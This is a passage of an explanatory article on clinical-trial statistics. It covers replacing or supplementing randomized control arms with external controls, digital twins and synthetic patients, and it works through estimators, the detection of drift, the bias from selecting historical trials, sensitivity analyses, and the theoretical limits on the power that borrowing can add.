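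The case for replacing the control arm is stronger when the expected effect is very large. If the drug in the example trial raised scores by 10 points, a 2-point drift would hardly matter, but a 3-point effect leaves much less room for error. Bertolini and colleagues accept even a fixed benchmark when doctors agree on how long patients normally survive and expect the drug to extend survival greatly.

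### From a fixed benchmark to generated patients

A fixed benchmark is a single number, such as the average outcome in published studies, and it stays the same whoever enrols. In the earlier example, where severe disease lowered scores by 10 points, the benchmark would be 48, the external patients' average. The trial's patients would average 50 without the drug, so a drug with no effect would appear to add 2 points.

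Matching avoids this by finding real external patients who resemble the treated ones. But one-to-one matching leaves most of a large database unused, and the matched patients' outcomes vary by chance as much as the treated patients' do. Matching works best when both sources recorded the same baseline characteristics and measured the outcome on similar schedules.

With digital twins, a prediction for each treated patient takes the place of a control patient. The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimator, is

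effect = average of Y − m(X) over the treated patients,

where Y is the observed outcome and m(X) is the twin's prediction from baseline data. A patient who scores 54 when the twin predicted 50 contributes 4 points. The model can learn from datasets with different measurements, visit schedules and gaps, and from patients who wouldn't qualify for the trial. It can also predict several outcomes at once, and researchers can check it against past patients whose data they held back.

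The most artificial way to build a control group is to generate the patients as well as their outcomes. A model first generates baseline profiles, then an outcome for each profile. Bertolini (2025), in *AI Digital Twins and Synthetic Data*, calls the result synthetic data, meaning artificial datasets with the statistical properties of real clinical data.

Errors can accumulate across these two steps. Suppose the generator gives severe disease to 60% of its patients instead of 50%, which lowers the control mean from 50 to 49. If it also makes every outcome 2 points too low, the mean falls to 47. Jingyuan Yang considers fully generated trials most useful for planning, when a sponsor can use them to test eligibility rules or sample sizes before enrolling anyone.

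Generated records also make the sample look larger than it is. A model trained on the 300 external controls in the example trial could produce 30,000 artificial patients, but they would contain no more information about the average outcome than the original 300. If a sponsor gave the drug to all 300 trial patients and analysed the artificial controls as if they were real people, the false positive rate would be about 8% instead of 2.5%, even with no drift.

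### Unlearn's estimator

The plug-in estimator is only as good as its model, so Bertolini and colleagues prefer a doubly robust estimator called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW):

effect = (average of Y − m(X) over treated patients) − (weighted average of Y − m(X) over external controls).

The weights are the propensity weights described earlier. Suppose the treated patients average 53 points and their digital twins average 47, a difference of 6. If the weighted external controls average 48 and the model predicted an average of 47 for them too, its predictions average 1 point too low. Subtracting this error from the difference gives an estimated effect of 5 points.

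This corrects only the model's error among external patients. If the trial's patients would have averaged 50 under the control treatment, the drug's true effect is 3 points and the estimate is still 2 points too high. PROCOVA would have removed this error too.

The correction is still valuable because flexible machine learning models often need a lot of data before their errors become negligible, and those errors carry over in full to the plug-in estimator. With AIPW, the remaining bias depends roughly on the product of the errors in the outcome model and the propensity model, so two fairly good models can be enough for a valid confidence interval if there is no drift.

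If the drug has the same effect on everyone and the unexplained variation is the same in both groups, the estimate's variance is approximately

κ² × (1/n₁ + 1/(γn₀)).

Here n₁ is the number of treated patients, n₀ is the number of external controls, and κ² is the outcome variance that the model can't explain. γ is the share of the external patients' information that remains after reweighting. It equals 1 when the two populations have the same baseline characteristics. If they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation on each of ten unrelated characteristics, γ is about one half. Bertolini and colleagues estimated γ values between 0.2 and 0.6 in their two reanalyses.

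They also calculate how large a single-arm trial must be to match the power of an evenly split randomized trial. If the model explains none of the variation,

single-arm patients / randomized trial patients = ¼ × (1 + n₁/(γn₀)).

With unlimited external data, the ratio is one quarter, so 100 treated patients could replace a randomized trial of 400. Enrolling no controls halves the trial's size, and removing chance variation in the control mean halves it again. With limited external data, this advantage can disappear. If there are only as many external controls as treated patients and γ is 0.2, the single-arm trial needs 600 patients to match the randomized trial of 400.

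Adding external patients never reduces their effective number, γn₀. But Bertolini and colleagues advise against collecting as much data as possible, because a broader collection is more likely to include unmeasured differences. The variance formula doesn't account for these differences because it covers only chance error.

Suppose the sponsor of the example trial gives the drug to all 300 trial patients and compares them with the 300 external controls. Without drift, power is 96%, compared with 69% for the original trial using only its 100 randomized controls. With 2 points of drift, the false positive rate is 69%. A model with an R² of 0.25 raises power without drift to 99%, but it raises the false positive rate with drift to 81%, because it shrinks the standard error without reducing the 2-point bias.

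### The ALS and Huntington's reanalyses

Bertolini and colleagues tested four methods on two completed randomized trials. They treated each arm as if it were a single-arm trial and compared it with external patients. The correct treatment effect was zero for the control arm, and for the treated arm they used the randomized trial's own estimate. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the outcome's standard deviation.

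| | ALS | Huntington's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tested | Celecoxib | Coenzyme Q10 |
| Trial patients | 300 | About 600 |
| External patients used to train the model | 13,496 | 19,446 |
| External patients who met the trial's main criteria | 4,643 | 12,775 |
| Outcomes | 2, at 12 months | 4, at 4 years |
| Error with AIPW | 6% | 14% |
| Error with the plug-in estimator | 11% | 14% |
| Error with matching or weighting | 11% | 20–23% |

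The 95% confidence intervals for these errors included zero for every method and outcome in ALS, and for most in Huntington's disease. The other methods typically had 40% to 60% less variance than one-to-one matching, and the two that used digital twins had the largest reductions.

These are good results for such simple eligibility matching. On the example trial's scale, errors of 6% and 14% are 0.6 and 1.4 points. Some of this error is chance, since even a perfect comparator would rarely match a small control arm exactly. But if the whole 1.4 points were drift that favoured the drug, the single-arm version of the example trial, without a prediction model, would have a false positive rate of about 40%.

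With 99 control patients, the ALS trial was too small to rule out a drift large enough to matter. The control patients' average outcome was uncertain by about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, equivalent to 2 points in the example trial. Bertolini and colleagues also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between methods.

Testing both arms adds less evidence than it seems to. For the treated arm, the error is approximately

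(treated mean − external mean) − (treated mean − randomized control mean) = randomized control mean − external mean.

The treated patients' outcomes cancel, leaving nearly the same comparison as in the control arm. The two analyses differ mainly in how they adjust for baseline characteristics, so averaging their errors doesn't combine two independent tests.

In another experiment, Bertolini and colleagues repeatedly resampled the external data so that patients resembling the trial's became scarcer. Errors grew for all four methods, but the plug-in estimator's stayed lowest. This supports their claim that a model can learn from patients who would make poor matches. However, they removed patients based on measured characteristics, so the experiment tested resistance to covariate shift, not drift.

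### Correcting for known differences

Sometimes researchers already know that external patients aren't comparable. Registry patients, for instance, don't experience the placebo effect of joining a trial. Bertolini and colleagues think matching and weighting are unlikely to work in such cases, and suggest correcting for the difference in the outcome model.

The analyst can recalibrate the model to published trial results. If a model trained on a registry predicts an average of 48 points for patients like those in earlier trials, but the placebo groups in those trials averaged 50, the analyst could add 2 points to every prediction. An operation or an injection may produce a different placebo response from a pill, so the analyst could take the size of that response from other studies or from clinical experts, then check how much the conclusion depends on it. In rare diseases, researchers can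 assume that the disease progresses along a particular curve and sometimes test that assumption against the trial's data afterwards.

Bertolini and colleagues leave a full analysis of these corrections to future work, so the ALS and Huntington's results provide little evidence of how well they work. Recalibration also requires its own exchangeability assumption, that the new trial's patients would have responded to placebo as the earlier trials' patients did. This may be more plausible than the original assumption about the registry, but a single-arm trial has no placebo patients to check it against.

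### Unlearn's earlier objection

Unlearn's founder, Charles Fisher, argued against replacing control arms with digital twins in *Synthetic Control Groups Don't Work*, written while he was the company's chief executive. He wrote that Unlearn was working on much the same idea in 2018. If each patient's twin could serve as that patient's control, trials would need half as many people and everyone could receive the new treatment. He concluded that it didn't work, at least not yet, because researchers would need to know that the model "generalizes exactly to the study population".

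He argued that every trial with only external controls requires "special, unverifiable knowledge", whether the controls are historical patients, matched patients or AI predictions. He recommended using digital twins to adjust randomized trials instead. He also insisted that digital twins are not synthetic controls, a term that in medicine usually means matched groups of real patients.

The two Unlearn papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Fisher asked whether AI could replace randomization. Bertolini and colleagues mainly ask how to analyse a trial that has no randomized controls, and for most of the paper they assume exchangeability, which they call ignorability and say may be their strongest assumption. It is essentially the unverifiable knowledge that Fisher objected to.

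They also note that most single-arm trials aren't meant to support approval. A company deciding whether to pay for a second trial can reasonably accept more uncertainty than a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug. But because a single-arm trial can need only a quarter as many patients, sponsors have a reason to choose one even when they could have randomized, and Fisher's objection then applies in full.

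All forms of replacement rest on the same assumption:

average outcome supplied by the comparator = average outcome the trial's patients would have had under the control treatment.

Replacing the control arm with matched patients requires exchangeability and successful matching. Using digital twins or generated records also requires a model that is accurate for the new trial's patients. Jingyuan Yang warns that accurate predictions for past patients don't guarantee accuracy for new ones, and a single-arm trial's own data can't show whether the model's predictions are wrong.

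### Partly virtual control arms

Van der Schaar and colleagues propose "partial virtual control groups" as a compromise, in which a minimum number of real patients receive the control treatment and digital twins make up the rest of the group. Their manifesto has co-authors from AstraZeneca, GSK, Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim and other organizations. Trials using this design could offer the new drug to more participants and compare it with several existing treatments, which would help where standard care differs between countries.

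Suppose the example trial randomizes 50 controls instead of 100, and the analysis gives the twins as much weight as another 50. If the twins' predictions are 2 points too low, the control mean is 1 point too low, half the error of full replacement. The real controls also provide some check on the twins' predictions. This is borrowing with a fixed discount, and its safety depends on the weight given to the twins and the number of real controls. The manifesto doesn't specify either, though it asks statisticians to help define criteria for judging these control arms. It also recommends running twins alongside live trials and comparing their predictions with what happens to patients.

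An appendix goes much further and suggests that simulated trials could replace the second of the two pivotal trials that regulators usually require. This is much harder to defend. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and about a 0.06% chance of passing two independent ones. A simulation needs an estimate of the new drug's effect, which would usually come mainly from the first trial. If that trial succeeded by chance, the simulation would probably reproduce the error.

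On 22 October 2026, Boehringer Ingelheim (2026) announced a partnership with Microsoft to build "a foundation for Digital Patient Twins" and bring treatments to patients sooner. *Boehringer & Microsoft* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the companies will study the feasibility of both hybrid control arms and synthetic ones, which use only existing patient data. They will start with lung health and hope to reduce the number of control patients.

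The project is still at an early stage, and Move the Needle's *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026) suggests that a useful next step would be to define the patients, the outcome and the role of the prediction. The role affects the risk of bias most. If treatment for a lung disease has improved since the model's training patients were followed, outdated predictions would do little harm when used as a covariate, but they would make the new drug look better than it is when used as the only control group.

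In McKinsey's *Lykke Hinsch Gylvin on the cutting edge of clinical trial design*, Boehringer's chief medical officer says that several of the company's studies use digital twins and that they help to minimize the number of patients on placebo. These twins may not be serving as virtual controls, since prognostic adjustment can also let a sponsor randomize fewer patients.

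## Can a small control arm reveal biased external data?

Yang and colleagues describe a hybrid trial's randomized controls as "the only direct check" on whether external controls behave like the trial's own. But sponsors usually borrow external controls so they can randomize fewer patients to the control treatment, and a smaller control arm makes this check weaker.

Galwey (2016), in *Supplementation of a clinical trial by historical control data*, asks whether dynamic borrowing is an illusion. Like Pocock, he treats the bias of the historical controls as a random quantity, but he points out that comparing old and new data gives only a poor estimate of its variance. An analyst who makes no strong assumption about that variance may therefore gain little or nothing from the historical data, whether the analysis is frequentist or Bayesian.

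Freidlin and Korn (2023), in *Augmenting randomized clinical trial data with historical control data*, apply the objection to precision medicine. A drug aimed at one molecular subtype of a disease has few eligible patients, so researchers often propose a small randomized trial with added historical controls. Using simple examples and completed studies, they argue that comparing outcomes between the randomized and historical control groups is unlikely to be useful in such trials.

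### How often the check works

In the example trial, the gap between the average outcomes of the 100 randomized controls and the 300 external controls has a standard error of √(100/100 + 100/300) = 1.15 points. A two-sided 5% test therefore needs a gap of more than 2.26 points. The true drift is only 2 points, so an observed gap of exactly that size would not be significant. The test detects the drift only when chance exaggerates it enough, which happens 41% of the time.

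Adding external controls would hardly improve detection, because most of the uncertainty comes from the randomized arm. Even an unlimited number would raise the detection rate only to 52%. Adding randomized controls helps, but slowly. In the table, only the number of randomized controls varies, with 200 treated patients, 300 external controls and a 2-point drift throughout. The last two columns show false positive rates.

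| Randomized controls | Chance of detecting the drift | Plain pooling | Test-then-pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 49% | 36% |
| 100 | 41% | 41% | 24% |
| 200 | 59% | 30% | 13% |
| 570 | 80% | 14% | 4% |

A sponsor who could randomize 570 patients to control would have little reason to borrow 300 from elsewhere.

Test-then-pool, which pools the control groups unless they differ significantly, has a false positive rate of 24% in the example trial. The test misses the drift in 59% of trials, and 41% of those then produce a false positive, the same rate as pooling without a test. Wied, Posch and Hilgers (2024) show in *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* that the pooled test statistic is uncorrelated with the gap between the control groups when patients are weighted equally, so passing the test doesn't make the pooled result any safer against a drift of this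 size. The test lowers the overall false positive rate only because trials that fail it use their own controls alone.

With no drift, test-then-pool has a false positive rate of about 3%, slightly above the nominal 2.5%. The rate is higher because when the randomized controls do unusually badly by chance, an ineffective drug looks good, and the pre-test is also more likely to reject the external controls that would have corrected the error. Power against a 3-point effect with no drift is 91%, compared with 69% for the trial alone, so the method works well if the external data are unbiased.

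A more sensitive pre-test partly solves the problem. At the 20% significance level, it detects the 2-point drift 67% of the time and lowers the false positive rate to about 13.5%, but it also discards a fifth of external datasets that have no drift.

Gradual discounting has the same problem because it relies on the same noisy gap. With 2 points of drift, the observed gap is smaller than 1 point in 19% of trials. In those trials, the SAM prior with δ = 2 would give the external controls a final weight of at least 86%.

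### What equivalence testing changes

A non-significant gap is weak evidence of compatibility. Suppose an analyst thinks that no drift and a 2-point drift are equally likely. The external data would pass the pre-test 95% of the time with no drift and 59% of the time with a 2-point drift, so a pass should lower the probability of drift only from 50% to 38%. An observed gap of 0.5 points, for example, would pass, but the 95% confidence interval for the drift would run from −1.8 to 2.8 points.

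The equivalence test described earlier, with a 2-point margin and a 5% error rate, lowers the false positive rate under a 2-point drift to about 3%. But it almost never allows pooling, so power without drift is 70%, one percentage point more than the trial has without external controls.

A wider margin allows more borrowing and more bias. With a 3-point margin, power without drift rises to 82%, but a 2-point drift gives a false positive rate of about 9%. That margin equals the effect the trial is meant to detect, and Wied and colleagues require a smaller one. They also derive a lower limit, below which even identical control groups would never pass. With 100 randomized controls, the margin must be between 1.9 and 3 points, and with 33 or fewer, no margin satisfies both conditions.

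Equivalence testing doesn't fully control false positives, even without drift. Yuan and co-authors suggested in 2019 that their two-step version would keep the false positive rate below its nominal level, but *On the two-step hybrid design for augmenting randomized trials using real-world data* (2025) reports that the method inflates the rate. This happens for the same reason as in test-then-pool. In the example trial with a 3-point margin, the rate without drift is 3.7% instead of 2.5%.

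Wied and colleagues try to limit the damage from a failed equivalence test with their "Fill-it-up" design, in which the trial pauses partway through to compare the randomized and historical controls. If they pass the equivalence test, the analyst pools them and recruitment ends. Otherwise, the trial continues to full size and the analyst leaves out the historical controls. For an effect of half a standard deviation and 500 historical controls, an ordinary trial would need 100 patients. Depending on the settings, the new design needs 54 to 74 if the controls pass the test and 100 to 138 if they don't.

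They report that the design keeps its error rate at 5%. However, for the pooled comparison, they define "no effect" as no advantage over the weighted average of both control groups. A drug no better than the randomized controls can still beat that average if the historical patients did worse. They recommend the design only for exceptional situations, when there is already good reason to believe the controls are comparable.

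### Choosing old trials by their results

The discussion so far has treated the external data as fixed in advance, but someone has to choose them, often from published trials whose results are already public. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, an October 2025 simulation study by Chiam, König and Posch, measures how much harm that choice can do.

The researchers simulated four or eight historical trials with 30 or 90 control patients each. On average, about 20% of control patients responded, and the true rate varied somewhat between trials. The new trial usually had 60 or 180 patients. The analysis used either test-then-pool, with a 10% pre-test, or a robust MAP prior with 10% of its weight on the vague component. The researchers ran each scenario 10,000 times and compared several ways of choosing the historical trials, some of which used the trials'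 results. They don't recommend any of the rules that use results, which imitate what a sponsor might do, deliberately or not, before writing the analysis plan.

The table gives false positive rates for the robust MAP prior with eight historical trials of 30 patients and moderate variation between trials. The first two columns of results are for a new trial of 60 patients. In the second, the control response rate rose over time, from about 14% in the oldest trial to 20% in the new one.

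| Historical trials used | No trend | Improving outcomes | No trend, 500 new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| All but the one with the highest response rate | 3.5% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Only those with response rates up to 20% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| The subset that maximizes the chance of success | 6.2% | 7.3% | 4.4% |

In the first column, the old and new trials came from the same population of trials, so there was no systematic drift until someone selected among them. Low response rates are often partly due to chance, and keeping only the trials with low rates lowers the expected control response. Using all eight trials raised power from 39% to 53%. Keeping only those with response rates at or below 20% raised it to 61% but doubled the false positive rate.

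The new trial's own controls can't reliably reveal the bias from the selection rules, which shifted the estimated effect by at most 3 percentage points. In a control arm of 30 patients, a 20% response rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

Chiam and colleagues then applied the same rules to the secukinumab trial, which had six placebo patients and could borrow from eight historical trials. With all eight, the estimated benefit was 33.5 percentage points, close to the 32.7 from the trial alone. The rule that maximized the chance of success kept only one historical trial and gave an estimate of 44.4 points. The inflated false positive rate persisted even in a hypothetical new trial of 3,000 patients.

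They advise considering every eligible historical trial, documenting the selection and justifying each exclusion. When a sponsor has left a trial out, they suggest adding an imaginary one to the analysis and working out what results it would need to change the conclusion. These steps are sensible, but they can't prove that nobody looked at the results before choosing the trials.

### What defenders of borrowing reply

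Zhu and colleagues, whose review includes several FDA co-authors, concede that no borrowing method can detect every incompatibility in a small sample, but argue that such methods still reduce large discrepancies. This holds in the example trial, where 4 points of drift would give a false positive rate of 93% with plain pooling but 7% with test-then-pool, because the pre-test detects the drift 93% of the time. Smaller drift is harder to detect. The false positive rate of test-then-pool is 12% at 1 point of drift and peaks at about 25% near 2.3 points, before falling to about 2.5% at 6 points. The pre-test therefore protects against large drift, but historical controls that have passed a sensible checklist are more likely to have moderate drift.

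They also argue that the fair comparison is with realistic alternatives, such as a trial with too little power or full borrowing with no safeguards. This seems right, but the result depends on what the sponsor would otherwise do. If the alternative is a single-arm trial, test-then-pool is a large improvement, with a false positive rate of 24% rather than 69% under a 2-point drift. If the alternative is the randomized trial without borrowing, test-then-pool adds 22 points of power when there is no drift but risks a tenfold increase in false positives when there is.

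Their last reply is that some methods don't need to detect drift. Prognostic adjustment stays unbiased however wrong the external outcomes are, and the randomization test keeps its error rate even when selection fails. This answers the objection for those two methods, though they have the limits on power described earlier, but not for dynamic borrowing. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a sponsor who shrinks the control arm expecting to borrow may end up borrowing little, which would make the trial less efficient than one with equal randomization.

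### How much drift would change the conclusion?

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes the trial can't establish whether drift exists. They pool the data and report how much drift would overturn the result.

Suppose the example trial ends with averages of 53 points for the treated patients, 51 for the randomized controls and 50 for the external controls. The trial data alone give an estimated benefit of 2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 4.4. The 1-point gap between the control groups is far from significant. Pooling the two groups gives a control mean of 50.25 and an estimated benefit of 2.75 points, with an interval from 1.05 to 4.45. Only the pooled result is significant, so the conclusion depends on the external data.

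External patients make up three quarters of the pooled controls, so each point of drift biases the estimate by 0.75 points. If drift made the external controls do 2 points worse, the analyst subtracts 1.5 points from the estimate, and the interval becomes −0.45 to 2.95. The tipping point is the smallest drift at which the interval includes zero. Here it is the uncorrected lower limit divided by the external share, or 1.05/0.75 = 1.4 points.

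In practice nobody knows the exact drift, but an analyst may be willing to set an upper limit. Gordon and Schuler (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials*, construct a confidence interval that allows for any bias up to a bound B:

(estimate − B − c × SE) to (estimate + B + c × SE).

The multiplier c is 1.96 when B is zero and falls towards 1.645 as B grows, because a large bias can push the estimate past only one end of the interval. If the drift is at most 1 point in either direction, B is 0.75 and c is 1.65, so the interval is

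2.75 ± (0.75 + 1.65 × 0.866), or 0.57 to 4.93.

It still excludes zero. (This calculation treats B as known, whereas their method also allows for uncertainty in estimating it.) Other limits on the drift give:

| Largest drift allowed | 95% interval for the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.05 to 4.45 |
| 1 point | 0.57 to 4.93 |
| 1.5 points | 0.20 to 5.30 |
| 2 points | −0.17 to 5.67 |

With this method, the conclusion holds up to about 1.8 points of drift, compared with 1.4 for the simple tipping point. The limit is higher because the smaller multiplier allows a 5% one-sided error when drift reaches the bound. A trial that must meet a one-sided 2.5% standard should keep the multiplier of 1.96, which brings the limit back to 1.4.

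Under that stricter version, external controls add power only if the analyst can rule out drifts of more than about 1.2 points. If the analyst must allow for 2 points of drift, power against a 3-point effect is only 41% even when there is no drift, compared with 69% for the trial alone.

Gordon and Schuler don't ask the analyst to guess the drift in points. They treat drift as the result of variables that nobody measured and calculate

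B = C_Y × C_D × S.

C_Y² is the share of the remaining outcome variance that those variables would explain. C_D² measures how strongly they distinguish trial patients from external ones, based on how much the average squared weight would grow if the analysis adjusted for them. Only S comes from the data. In the example, S is the standard error times the square root of the number of patients, 0.866 × √600 = 21.2.

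The robustness value is the strength that C_Y² and C_D² would both need to overturn the result. In the example it is about 0.06, so an unmeasured factor could be enough if it explained 6% of the remaining variance and distinguished the two groups of patients to the same degree. A good prognostic score often explains more than that, so the result is fragile.

In the simulations, bias came from one unmeasured yes-or-no characteristic whose frequency differed between external patients and trial patients. The bound exceeded the true bias in every scenario, and false positive rates returned to near those of an ordinary trial. An ordinary trial needed about 160 patients for 80% power. The bounded analysis needed roughly half as many in the best case, when the bias favoured the drug, and at least 10% fewer in every other case. Increasing the external controls from 500 to 1,000 improved efficiency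 little, and could slightly reduce it when bias was present.

The simulations supplied the true values of C_Y and C_D, so these results show what the method can do when the analyst knows the strength of the confounding. Gordon and Schuler acknowledge that these values are unknown in a real trial. One way to choose plausible values is to leave out a measured variable, such as disease severity, and see how much difference it makes. This assumes that the unmeasured variables matter no more than the measured ones. That may be reasonable for a missing blood test, but less so for ten years of improvement in supportive care, which is unlikely to resemble any variable recorded at baseline.

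Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, express the same idea on a different scale. They measure bias in standard errors of the unbiased estimate, which here is the trial-only estimate. The b-value is the largest bias that would leave the conclusion unchanged, and the 1.8-point limit corresponds to a b-value of about 1.4. They advise against relying on the simple pooled estimate or test-then-pool, and prefer a "soft-thresholding" estimator that limits the harm from a large bias.

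The E-value, which comes from observational research, is the minimum association, expressed as a relative risk, that an unmeasured factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away the observed effect. If a treatment appears to double the chance of recovery, the E-value is 2 + √(2 × 1) = 3.4, so the factor would have to be associated with a 3.4-fold difference in each. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2026 extension to hybrid trials that compares the required confounding with the remaining imbalance between randomized and external controls. This comparison helps interpret the E-value, but a small control arm measures that imbalance imprecisely too.

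Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for treatment effect twice using internal and external controls*, propose testing for the effect both with and without the external controls. Reporting both results at least makes any reliance on external data visible. But agreement between them doesn't prove that the external controls are compatible with the randomized ones. In the worked example, the two estimates differ by only 0.75 points. Chance could easily explain that difference, but so could 1 point of drift.

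Someone still has to decide how much drift is plausible. Galwey recommends comparing a range of assumptions and provides a graphical tool for doing so, which he illustrates with ALS trials. He found that different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions, and he expects stakeholders to disagree about which to use. In the worked example, a sponsor confident that drift is below 1 point would conclude that the drug works, but a regulator who can't rule out a drift of 2 points would not.

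## Can borrowing raise power without more false positives?

In many standard trial designs, no test can gain power from external controls and still keep its false positive rate at 2.5% however far those controls have drifted. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved this for every method of borrowing, including dynamic ones, in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*. Most of the disagreement is about whether a regulator should insist on the 2.5% limit regardless of drift.

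### Why dynamic borrowing doesn't escape the limit

The proof relies on a uniformly most powerful test. Among tests that keep false positives at or below 2.5%, a test is uniformly most powerful if no other has higher power against any effect. In the example trial, that test is the ordinary comparison of the treated patients with the 100 randomized controls, which has 69% power against a 3-point effect.

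The argument has three steps:

1. The external data exist before the trial produces any results, so the analysis treats them as fixed numbers.
2. Any borrowing method therefore amounts to a list of trial results that count as success. The external data affect which results are on the list, but only the trial's own results can vary.
3. A borrowing method is thus a test of the trial's data. If it keeps false positives at 2.5%, it is one of the tests that the uniformly most powerful test already equals or beats.

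Dynamic borrowing borrows when the trial and external data agree and stops when they don't. It can still borrow misleading external data, because the trial's results vary by chance and sometimes agree with those data. The three steps hold no matter how the method draws up its list.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a planned trial of 40 children who all receive a cancer drug. The drug is of no interest if only 20% of children respond. With a one-sided 5% test, the trial needs 13 responders to succeed. In an earlier trial of the same drug, 12 of 40 adults responded. The borrowed patients here are treated patients rather than controls, but the logic is the same. The table shows the results of borrowing from the adults and requiring a 95% posterior probability that the children's response rate exceeds 20%.

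| Analysis | Responders needed | False positive rate | Power if 40% of children respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children only | 13 | 4.3% | 87% |
| Adults at half weight | 12 | 8.8% | 93% |
| Weight depends on agreement with the children | 11 | 16% | 96% |

To bring false positives back below 5%, the analyst can require a probability of 97% in the second row or 99% in the third. Both analyses then need 13 responders, which makes them identical to the children-only test. Test-then-pool also becomes the children-only test under the same limit on false positives.

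A more unusual rule borrows only when the children's response rate exactly matches the adults'. With 30 responders among 100 adults, the analyst can adjust this rule so that it has a 4.7% false positive rate and still differs from the original test. But the trial would then succeed if 12 children responded and fail if 13 did.

### Which trials the limit covers

Uniformly most powerful tests exist for one-sided questions about a single group when the outcome follows one of several common distributions, including the binomial, Poisson, and normal with known variance. They also exist for one-sided comparisons of two normal means with the same known variance, as in the example trial. The limit applies however many historical trials the analyst borrows from, and whether the borrowing is for one arm or both.

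For two-sided tests and comparisons of two response rates, the best available test is usually most powerful only among unbiased tests, which are tests whose chance of detecting any real effect is at least the nominal false positive rate. A borrowing method could have more power against some effects, but only if its power against others fell below that rate.

Basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once, are a more substantial exception. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that no single test is best against every combination of effects, so it is sensible to optimize borrowing for the combinations that matter most. But the paper also notes that most borrowing methods were not designed to control false positives, and suggests that a multiple testing procedure may be better when strict control is required.

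The proof's first step, treating the external data as fixed, also matters. With no drift, pooling raised power in the example trial from 69% to 93% with a 2.5% false positive rate. This is consistent with the proof because the 2.5% is an average over all the external samples that chance might have produced. Once the sponsor has a particular sample, the rate is 1.2% if the sample's average is exactly right and 4.6% if it is one standard error (0.58 points) too low. Repeating the trial with the same external data would repeat any error in that average.

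### What a limit on drift allows

The proof requires a test to control false positives whatever the trial's true control mean is. A sponsor might offer a weaker guarantee, such as controlling false positives only when drift is at most 2 points.

In the example trial, pooling can keep false positives at 2.5% under a 2-point drift only if the significance threshold rises from 1.70 to 3.20 points. With that threshold, power is 41% when there is no drift, compared with 69% for the trial alone. If drift makes the external controls do 2 points better than they otherwise would, power falls to 2.5%.

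When drift is possible, an analyst can do better than plain pooling by giving the external controls less weight. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, lets us calculate the highest power any test could have. The table assumes a true effect of 3 points and no actual drift. Every test in it keeps false positives at 2.5% for drift up to the limit in the first column.

| Largest drift allowed | Power, pooled test | Power, best possible test | Weight on external controls in best test |
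|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 93% | 93% | 75% |
| 0.5 points | 86% | 86% | 64% |
| 1 point | 74% | 78% | 50% |
| 1.5 points | 58% | 71% | 30% |
| 2 points | 41% | 69% | 0% |

If the test must allow for 2 points of drift, the best one ignores the external controls, so no borrowing method can improve on 69% power. A limit of 1 point leaves room for a gain but doesn't guarantee one. If the external controls did 1 point better than they should have, the best test in that row would have 59% power, less than the trial alone.

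Borrowing can therefore add power without exceeding the planned false positive rate if investigators can justify a tight limit on drift. That justification has to come mainly from knowledge of the disease and the data sources, because 100 randomized controls are too few to measure drift that precisely.

### Do covariates offer a way out?

Zhu and colleagues reply that the proof assumes a simple parametric model, such as normal outcomes with a known variance. Real analyses often adjust for baseline covariates without assuming how those covariates relate to the outcome. In such semiparametric problems, a uniformly most powerful test may not exist, and they cite several borrowing methods as evidence that power gains are possible.

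The proof doesn't cover these problems, and a prognostic score, for instance, can raise power without adding false positives. But a test that controls false positives under weaker assumptions must also control them in the special case where outcomes are normal and the covariates predict nothing, and the original limit applies there. Covariates make it possible to gain power by learning which patients tend to do well. They don't make it safe to borrow the external controls' average outcome, which provides most of the power gained by pooling. The randomization test controls false positives at any drift, but whether it gains or loses power depends on the size of the drift.

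Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, provide a further test of this reply because their model includes covariates. They combine a randomized trial with an observational study that estimates the same treatment's effect with an unknown amount of bias, and ask how well any method can perform in the worst case.

For a single best estimate, the answer is encouraging. If the analyst knew that the bias was at most B, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error would be roughly

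variance of the pooled estimate + the smaller of (variance of the trial-only estimate, B²).

An analyst who knew B could achieve this by pooling when B is smaller than the trial's standard error and using the trial alone otherwise. Chen and colleagues show that their "anchored thresholding" estimator can do nearly as well without knowing B. It measures the gap between the trial and observational estimates, shrinks that gap towards zero by a set amount, and subtracts the shrunken gap from the observational estimate. It then combines the result with the trial estimate.

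The same approach works for control means. In the example trial, the gap between the control groups has a standard error of 1.15 points, and the analyst could shrink the gap by that amount. If the randomized controls average 51 and the external controls 48, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.85. Adding 1.85 to the external mean corrects it to 49.85, and the combined control mean is 0.25 × 51 + 0.75 × 49.85 = 50.1. The combined mean stays within 0.87 points of the randomized mean, however large the gap. If the gap is smaller than 1.15 points, it shrinks to zero and the analyst pools the groups without a correction.

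If the analyst knows that the bias is small, pooling the data and then widening the confidence interval by the largest possible bias can still give a shorter interval than the trial alone. Without that knowledge, no method can detect that the bias is small and safely shorten the interval to match. An interval that must be valid for biases up to B has to be about as wide when the actual bias is zero as when it is B.

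This result concerns how interval widths shrink as the datasets grow, so it doesn't rule out narrowing the intervals by a constant factor. It also applies to more flexible models that include the one Chen and colleagues studied, such as semiparametric models, because an interval that is valid in the larger model must also be valid in the smaller one.

In the example trial, pooling can improve the estimate while making the conclusions drawn from it less reliable. With 1 point of drift, pooling lowers the average squared error from 1.50 to 1.31, but the usual 95% interval then contains the true effect only 86% of the time, and the false positive rate is 14%. A company choosing which drug to develop further might prefer the pooled estimate, but a regulator who relies on the test has reason not to.

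### Accepting a declared increase
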